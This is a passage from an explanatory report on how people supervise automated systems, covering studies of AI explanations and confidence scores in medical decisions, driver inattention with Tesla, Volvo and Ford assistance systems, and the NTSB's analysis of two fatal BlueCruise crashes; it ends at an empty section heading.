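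On average, the explanations still helped by about 3.3 points. At these rates, they would help on average with any model that was right more than 44% of the time. The experiment shows that explanations are a poor safeguard against wrong advice, but not that developers should remove them.

Khanna and colleagues also varied whether the model named one drug or gave probabilities for its top two, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them. The researchers report that probabilities therefore made explanations more harmful, but the averages suggest otherwise.

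| Average points on the correct drug | One drug named | Two drugs with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Wrong advice, with explanation | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Right advice, no explanation | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Right advice, with explanation | 95.6 | 91.7 |

Students who got wrong advice did better with probabilities whether or not they saw an explanation. Explanations lowered scores more when probabilities were shown, partly because students who saw probabilities without explanations had higher scores to begin with. The probabilities may have helped simply because the display included a second drug, which was sometimes the right one. When the advice was right, students scored three or four points lower with probabilities.

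One policy Khanna and colleagues consider is to show explanations only when the model's confidence is high. This would reduce the number of wrong answers that come with explanations, but the wrong answers still shown with one would have both a high confidence score and a persuasive argument.

Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with an AI system. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the system showed either its confidence alone, similar images, a heat map of the important regions or an explanation written by a language model.

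The written explanations affected lay people most. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says the explanations improved their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, lay people would benefit on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

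The physicians were less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment, particularly if it came with a written explanation. This may help explain why the Pakistani physicians, who could consult ChatGPT at any point, did so much worse with its flawed advice. Asking for a judgment first does not fully solve the problem, however. Khanna's students all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and explanations still led many of them to switch from the correct drug.

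### Learning to discount a misleading score

People who work with an overconfident system for long enough might learn to discount its scores. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The puzzle gave no clue, so they could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

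| AI's scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high scores on wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for scores that were consistently too high or too low, and eventually did as well as those with undistorted scores. Reversed scores were much harder to adjust for, and 44% of the participants who saw them failed to learn the pattern.

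The experiment made learning easy. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. At its normal accuracy, Lester's pill checker would make 25 errors in about 1,600 vials. An average American community pharmacy dispenses that many in under ten days, but its pharmacists would rarely learn of the errors they missed, just like doctors whose patients never come back. An update to the model could also change what its scores mean, so that a correction people had learned to make would become harmful.

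### Which confidence errors are hazardous

A wrong output shown with high confidence is the most dangerous of these errors, because it removes the operator's reason to check. Calibrating the confidence scores makes such errors rarer but cannot eliminate them. A system that withholds answers when the same score is low will still show them, and an explanation can make them more convincing. They do the least harm when the operator has independent evidence and looks at it before seeing the system's answer.

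Low confidence in a correct output is hazardous when the operator's own judgment is likely to be wrong. In a pharmacy, it may only make the pharmacist check a vial again. In Fregosi's experiment, it led most people who had made a mistake to keep it, and a doctor who dismissed a correct, low-confidence warning of heart failure could likewise keep a mistaken diagnosis. A developer who lowers every score to be safe will cause more of these errors.

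An abstention is hazardous when the operator takes it to mean that nothing is wrong. The danger is greatest when doing nothing is the default, as with a treatment that a doctor has to order. A system could reduce this danger by requiring the doctor to record a decision about each disease for which it gave no answer, though the clinicians in Jabbour's study had to rate every disease and still missed more treatments.

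An average such as the expected calibration error does not measure how often operators misjudge a system's confidence scores or abstentions. To find out, developers need to show operators the system's most confident errors, its least confident correct answers, and its abstentions on patients who have the disease, and record what the operators do. The confidence rating of a driver-monitoring system and the score beside a suggested face match need the same kind of test.

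## Test-track and road studies of drivers supervising assisted driving

Level 2 driver assistance, a category defined by the engineering body SAE International, keeps the car in its lane and matches its speed to the traffic ahead. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are both Level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible for the car and must watch the road the whole time and take over whenever necessary. Drivers usually get no message when the car fails to detect something, unlike the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, who saw a message when the model withheld its prediction.

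A car can sound an alarm about an obstacle only if it has detected the obstacle. If its sensors miss a bag lying in the lane, its speed and display stay the same. A car that has detected the bag also drives on normally until it's time to brake, so a driver who waits to see what the car will do finds out with little time left to act. A mammogram that software has left unmarked also gives no warning of a missed finding, but a radiologist can look at it for another minute.

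### Half an hour without trouble, then an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who supervise a very reliable car step in when it fails. The 106 drivers, like the researchers, worked at Volvo Cars, but none had a job developing automation. On a Swedish test track, each supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with special software that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

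In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it. The drivers received no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle, an inflatable car, appeared. The test car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, and only one driver had started to steer by then.

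The other two experiments gave drivers much more help, but the car no longer braked for the obstacle. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their responsibility for safety. Another 60 had half an hour of mostly classroom training, which included a video of the car failing to detect an object in the road. All 76 got a warning on the display if they looked away for too long, and 30 of them also got one if they took their hands off the wheel. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the warnings.

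| Preparation | Warnings | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes off the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training session | Eyes off the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training session | Eyes off the road or hands off the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The warnings worked as intended. None of the drivers who had read the manual looked away for more than eight seconds, and drivers who were required to hold the wheel mostly did. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle, and the differences in crash rates between the groups could have been due to chance.

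One failure did not prepare every driver for the next. Of the 16 drivers who had read the manual, six did nothing when the car drifted into the neighbouring lane halfway through the drive. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit a bag in their path.

### Seeing the obstacle and leaving it to the car

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the danger but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. They compare it to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. One driver said he was about to steer around the bag but didn't, because he thought the car would. A warning to look up can help a distracted driver, who doesn't see the danger in time, but it is useless to someone who is already looking at the bag.

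This mistake is automation bias, since the driver trusts the absence of a warning over what he sees. But "omission error" describes it poorly, because many of these drivers noticed the bag and did nothing about it, whereas the medical students who prescribed a dangerous drug when no alert appeared may never have noticed the danger. In Smith's scheme the missed bag is "expected with error", because the developers knew about the limitation. Most of the drivers had also had a lesson on it.

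In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. Drivers who crashed reacted later than those who did not at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel reacted no sooner than the others. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

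The drivers gave those explanations after the crash, when "I trusted the car" is a natural thing to say, and the pilots' phantom memories are a reason to treat such explanations with caution. The trust ratings have the same weakness, because the researchers asked for them only afterwards. Drivers who crashed rated the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The late reactions are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

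Distraction also played a larger part than the study's summary suggests. According to that summary, the 28% crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. The five manual readers who crashed did look ahead continuously for the last five seconds. But among drivers who had the training session, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at least once in that time, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Too much trust probably makes drivers both watch the road less and react later to what they see, so the same driver will often have both problems.

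The rate of 28% is a poor guide to ordinary roads. The track had no other traffic, researchers sat in the back, and a few drivers said that hitting the target in a test was probably not dangerous. No group drove without assistance, so the experiments cannot show how many drivers would have hit the bag anyway. A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared drivers with and without assistance. They took their first action significantly later, and closer to a collision, when using hands-off assistance than when driving manually. It found an isolated difference in how soon they looked at a danger, which the researchers suspect was a statistical fluke. This pattern fits an expectation mismatch better than distraction.

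### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

A half-hour track test cannot show how drivers behave once they are used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by lending people cars fitted with cameras for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on the first study, which used Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

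Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, extended that study from 10 drivers to 29. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time each group spent on tasks such as handling a phone, using the car's screen or eating.

| Software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
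|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After one update (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but less careful by the end. However, they hardly used it. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers with the original software used Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour and drove hands-free for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes. The ten drivers with one update used it for a total of roughly 36 minutes. They spent about nine of those minutes on tasks such as eating and grooming, and a single long meal could account for much of that.

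The third group provides the firmest evidence, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. From the beginning, these drivers were distracted for about a third of that time. The newer software kept the steering active in more places, which may have encouraged them to relax, but the researchers had also changed the training. The earlier groups learned about the system's limits and when to use it, while the third group heard more about its benefits. The third group also drove more miles. Any of these differences could explain why they relaxed so soon.

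Drivers may also be saving some distracting tasks for when the system is steering. A driver who plans to eat a sandwich on the way to work may wait for a quiet stretch of motorway and switch on Pilot Assist first, which is arguably safer than eating while steering. That could explain some of the gap between the columns within a fortnight, but it wouldn't by itself explain why distraction increased over the month.

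### Learning what the alerts will tolerate

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers adapt to a system's warnings. They gave 14 people with no experience of Level 2 systems a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a light and displayed a message. If the driver didn't respond, it beeped, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

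The drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Only 72 alerts got past the first stage. Of those, 16 ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

| Alerts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers were looking away from the road more and doing more things unrelated to driving. They had learned how long they could do so before the car started beeping, and then responded in time, so the number of serious alerts fell by 64%. A manufacturer that counted only those alerts might conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

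The alerts were a poor measure of attention. A hand resting on the wheel doesn't turn it, so drivers often got an alert while holding the wheel as Tesla requires. In week 1, they had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alert sequences that the researchers could code. Drivers learn from such alerts to nudge the wheel, and in 126 cases they did so with a knee or another part of the body. By week 4, the share of sequences that began with a hand on the wheel had fallen to 43%. More of the alerts were therefore justified, but mainly because drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more.

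Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers who learn a system's rules so quickly would also learn better ones. That seems right. Cameras that track the driver's eyes, which hands-free systems depend on, can enforce a better rule than a sensor in the steering wheel. But Mueller and colleagues also point out that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so a camera would have recorded the five manual readers who ran into the bag as fully attentive.

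Existing driver-monitoring cameras also have simpler weaknesses. IIHS engineers tested 14 partial automation systems by covering the camera's lens, hiding the driver's face, and having the driver look down or take their hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of the systems met every requirement, although Ford's came close. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise was nevertheless in use in two fatal crashes.

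Another approach is to have the driver share the steering. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners that linked shared steering to keeping hands on the wheel. Shared steering is close to what Victor and colleagues recommend, a car that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and holding the wheel made no difference on the test track, so any benefit would have to come from drivers understanding that they are still needed.

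### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the US regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot for nearly three years and analysed 956 crashes, according to Quartz. In December 2023, before the investigation ended, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to update their software. Tesla had concluded that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

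When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much Autopilot let them do. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because some cars with the update had crashed and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns.

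The "gap" NHTSA describes between expectations and capabilities resembles the expectation mismatch on the Swedish track. The term "misuse" covers both a driver watching a film and one watching the road and waiting for the car to brake. More prominent warnings, part of Tesla's remedy, should help the first driver more than the second. NHTSA notes that the remedy was also meant to reduce mode confusion, in which drivers are mistaken about what the system is currently doing. That is closer to the second driver's problem, although a driver can know that Autopilot is on and still be wrong about whether it will stop for a fire engine.

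Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but it too requires a fully attentive driver. Its name may mislead drivers, as Mueller and colleagues suggest that names and advertising lead some drivers to expect a car that drives itself. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes similar attitudes among some 600 owners of Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla cars who regularly used their cars' assisted-driving systems.

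Two federal investigations of Full Self-Driving were under way in 2026. The first began in October 2024 and concerns poor visibility, such as fog or glare. NHTSA had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded this investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars. The agency is concerned that the system may neither detect that its view has deteriorated nor warn the driver. The driver would then be supervising a much worse system with no sign that anything had changed. The second investigation began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

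In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act on drivers who fall asleep in moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat, 17 of them from that year. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. The videos can't show how common this is, since an unknown number of sleeping drivers went unfilmed. But if they are genuine, they show that the safeguards can fail to stop even sleep, the most obvious kind of inattention, which is easier to detect than a driver's mistaken expectation about the car.

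### Could assistance still prevent more crashes than it causes?

Drivers also fall asleep in ordinary cars, and a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance may save them. The same system could therefore cause some crashes but prevent more. Whether it does depends heavily on how drivers respond when the car fails to deal with an obstacle, which is very hard to measure on real roads. On the test track, supervising drivers hit 28% of such obstacles. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the car fails to deal with one in every 1,000 obstacles it needs to avoid, and that drivers without assistance hit one in 10,000. At the test-track rate, supervising drivers would have nearly three times as many crashes as unassisted drivers. If they hit only 3% of the obstacles the car failed to deal with, they would have 70% fewer.

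Comparing crashes per mile with and without assistance doesn't show whether assistance prevents crashes, because drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether assistance is on or off. If 90% of assisted miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, assisted driving will have 1.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.4, so assistance will appear to halve the crash rate even though it has no effect.

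Crash data on cars with and without the equipment avoid some of this difficulty. IIHS and an affiliated institute studied such data for Nissan and BMW models. According to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*, adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the components of Level 2 assistance, were associated with fewer crashes. This does not establish that the features prevent crashes, because cars with them often have automatic emergency braking as well, and their buyers may differ from buyers of other cars. Mueller and colleagues distinguish emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, which have a record of preventing certain crashes, from Level 2 assistance, which they treat as a convenience whose net effect on safety still needs assessing.

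Records of individual crashes are better at showing how driver assistance can fail than how often it does. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected to be in use, with about two dozen deaths. The system's role in a crash can also be unclear. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, at 73 mph and killed a woman inside. The driver said that an assistance system was engaged, while Tesla's head of self-driving said that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Both could be true, and a database entry that reads "engaged" would not show whether the system failed to stop the car or the driver prevented it from stopping.

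Fully driverless cars have much better evidence in their favour. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas. That figure does not apply to Level 2 cars, because a Waymo has no supervisor who might leave a problem to the car. Teoh and colleagues had Waymo's mileage, and they read each crash description because only 22% of the reported crashes involving such vehicles could have been serious enough for a police report. For a fair comparison of Level 2 cars, researchers would also need to know which miles drivers covered with the system on, on which roads, and whether they were watching. The public federal records contain much less information. When Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*,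 reported the latest deaths that November, the records they relied on were partly redacted.

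## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free driving system

In 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise ran into stationary cars on motorways at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, and the second in Philadelphia on 3 March. Both drivers were in 2022 Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered away.

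The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both crashes. It looks for the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the events from the cars' recordings, police evidence and a test of the driver-monitoring system.

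BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, as long as they keep watching the road. In both crashes, the car failed to brake for the obstacle and wrongly classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before impact. This classification error matters because driver monitoring is supposed to ensure that someone is ready to step in when the car misses an obstacle.

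### Why the car did not brake for stopped vehicles

The Mach-E detects obstacles with radar and a forward-facing camera. Its adaptive cruise control uses these sensors to slow the car behind slower traffic. A separate collision warning flashes and chimes, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not respond to any vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, especially at long range, and braking for a bridge could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the restriction. A driver could easily have seen the car stop behind queues many times and concluded that it would stop for any vehicle, but the sensors would have detected most of those vehicles moving first.

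Automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit for vehicles, but it requires the combined radar and camera data to reach the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary car at night and high speed. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car on a fast, dark motorway. In Smith and colleagues' scheme, the missed obstacle was "expected with error", like the bag on the Swedish test track.

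### San Antonio: twelve seconds to see the car

The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, was driving home to Houston at 9:48 p.m. and following directions to a charging station. He was travelling in the centre lane at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit.

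The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was sparse. The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

The Ford alerted its driver twice for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. The driver-monitoring system also recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before impact.

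| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen in the centre console |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

In the NTSB's analysis, his three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, about one second in total. The factual section of the same report gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds, which was probably meant as the length of the longest single glance.

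The driver's first glance ended when he was about 350 feet from the Honda. If he had recognised the danger then and braked hard within a second and a half, he would have had just enough room to stop. By the end of the second glance he was about 130 feet away, too close to stop.

Throughout these five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. He later told the police, referring to the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but acknowledged that he might have glanced at the screen. He may have been sincere, like the pilots who remembered confirming an engine fire.

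Nobody knows what the car's forward sensors detected, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Data from another module show that automatic braking was switched on but the car never requested braking. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The first problem would call for better sensors, and the second for a different threshold or better software.

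### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars moments before a 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died.

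This time the module saved the last two seconds of sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Detection in the car's path |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, now one lane to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | The same vehicle, and a request for a collision warning |

The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection 0.4 seconds before impact came from radar alone. Braking at full force from that moment would have slowed the car by only about 9 mph.

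The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal standard of 0.08, based on a hospital test more than three hours later. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The car's monitoring camera detects only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness detection feature measures variations in the driver's steering, so it can't be used while BlueCruise is steering.

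She also seems to have been holding a phone. A photograph taken by the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and her thumb wrapped around a dark, rectangular object at the top of the wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment. The NTSB never had access to the phone, so it could not tell whether she was using an app or whether the screen was on.

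Speed reduced the time everyone had to react. On this curve, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet, a distance that takes about five seconds to cover at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45. But the Genesis may have blocked the view for part of that time. It had changed lanes by two seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, but the recording starts too late to show when.

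Calculated roughly, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as a car can on a dry road needs about 385 feet to stop from 72 mph and 200 feet from 45 mph. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until the Ford was 209 feet away, even a sober and attentive driver could not have stopped in time from 72 mph, although she might have swerved. She could just have stopped from 45 mph. If the view had cleared much earlier, an attentive driver could have stopped from either speed.

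Ford offers cruise control that follows the speed limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB infers that it was off, because it would have held the car to 65 mph. This assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. If the car instead used its map, which still gave the limit as 55, the feature would have allowed 75 and could have been on. The car does not record whether the feature was on.

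### How the monitoring system mistook both drivers for attentive

The monitoring camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the console screen, the instruments or the windshield. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a first alert. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

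But the timer restarts whenever the system detects a glance at the windshield lasting at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could look at the console for 4.8 seconds out of every five without getting an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet during each look.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the monitoring system followed this rule correctly. None of the driver's looks at the screen in that time exceeded even the two-second maximum that NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends for in-car devices. The system measured his gaze accurately but used a poor definition of attention, much as the lane-keeping function in Smith and colleagues' example measured its distance from the wrong line.

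Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, uses a better definition. To earn full marks, a system has to count repeated glances away from the road, including those that total ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so he would have exceeded the limit. Another alert might still not have prevented the crash, since he had already received two and gone back to looking at the screen.

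Investigators found a different weakness when they tested how the Philadelphia driver seemed to have held her phone. They had a man sit in a parked Mach-E and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether he held it upright or sideways. Without the phone, it correctly classified a look at the top of the wheel as "Instruments".

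This is probably because a raised phone lies in almost the same direction as the road. The camera can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze, but it can't determine whether the driver is focusing on a screen an arm's length away or a car 300 feet ahead. It also can't see objects between the top of the wheel and the windshield. Changing the timer would not help, because the system registers no glance away from the road. Euro NCAP therefore tests separately whether a system can detect a phone held at the wheel.

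The test shows that the driver could have read her phone without getting an alert, but not that she did. If she was looking past it at the road, the system classified her gaze correctly and alcohol may explain why she didn't react. The NTSB takes the phone's position as a sign that she was avoiding alerts, but she may have put it there just to make it easy to glance at both the phone and the road.

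These errors are the opposite of the false alerts that Tesla drivers received while holding the wheel. When the system wrongly classifies a distracted driver as attentive, it gives no alert, so the driver has no cue to look up. The confidence rating doesn't help, because the driver never sees it.

### Why rare hazards are easy to miss

The San Antonio driver's two longer glances at the road might have been enough to notice a stopped car if he had been expecting one. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to reach 80% accuracy, and older ones about 0.45. In another experiment, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

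An invented example shows why expectations have such an effect. Suppose a driver is ten times as likely to glimpse a dark shape when a car is blocking the lane as when the lane is clear. If the lane is blocked in half of all scenes, there is a 91% chance that it is blocked when the driver glimpses the shape. If it is blocked in only 1% of scenes, the chance is 9%. That is still high enough to justify a second look, but a driver who is reading directions may turn back to the screen instead.

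Looking away also slows drivers' responses after they look up. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, hazards began to develop only after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds and crashed more often.

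Most of the stationary objects that a car's radar detects on a motorway are harmless, so Ford requires strong evidence before the car brakes for one. The driver and the software both tend to dismiss a stopped car because real hazards are rare, so their failures tend to coincide, like those of mammogram readers and their software.

Drivers may pay less attention in situations that seem less risky, according to research the NTSB cites. A nearly empty motorway at night seems easy, but BlueCruise was least able to respond to a stopped car in those conditions.

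The rarity of hazards is also a reason to be cautious about experiments in which they are common. A radiologist may miss a larger share of cancers in a screening programme, where cancer is rare, than in a test set with many cancers.

### What the NTSB concluded and recommended

The NTSB gives each accident a "probable cause" and lists the factors that contributed to it.

| | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
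|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | The driver failed to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment |
| Philadelphia | The driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed |

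The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require driver-monitoring systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and give alerts soon enough to keep drivers from looking away for long. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic braking switched off, and to allow less speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the systems can do.

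In its remaining two recommendations, the NTSB calls for Level 2 cars to record how their assistance systems were working and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes and other incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla learned of 83% of its cases from data that its cars transmitted, so differences in crash detection may explain much of the gap.

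The NTSB had asked for better data in 2017 and for monitoring standards in 2020. NHTSA planned a rule on recording data from partial automation but dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and scheduled the rule to cover all new vehicles from July 2026.

The United States has gone further on automatic braking, which, unlike another alert, can work even if the driver never looks up. A standard issued in 2024, which most new vehicles must meet by September 2029, requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, even in the dark. At speeds up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it started to brake 146 feet away. According to a study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal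 injury is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

### Ford's and the regulator's responses

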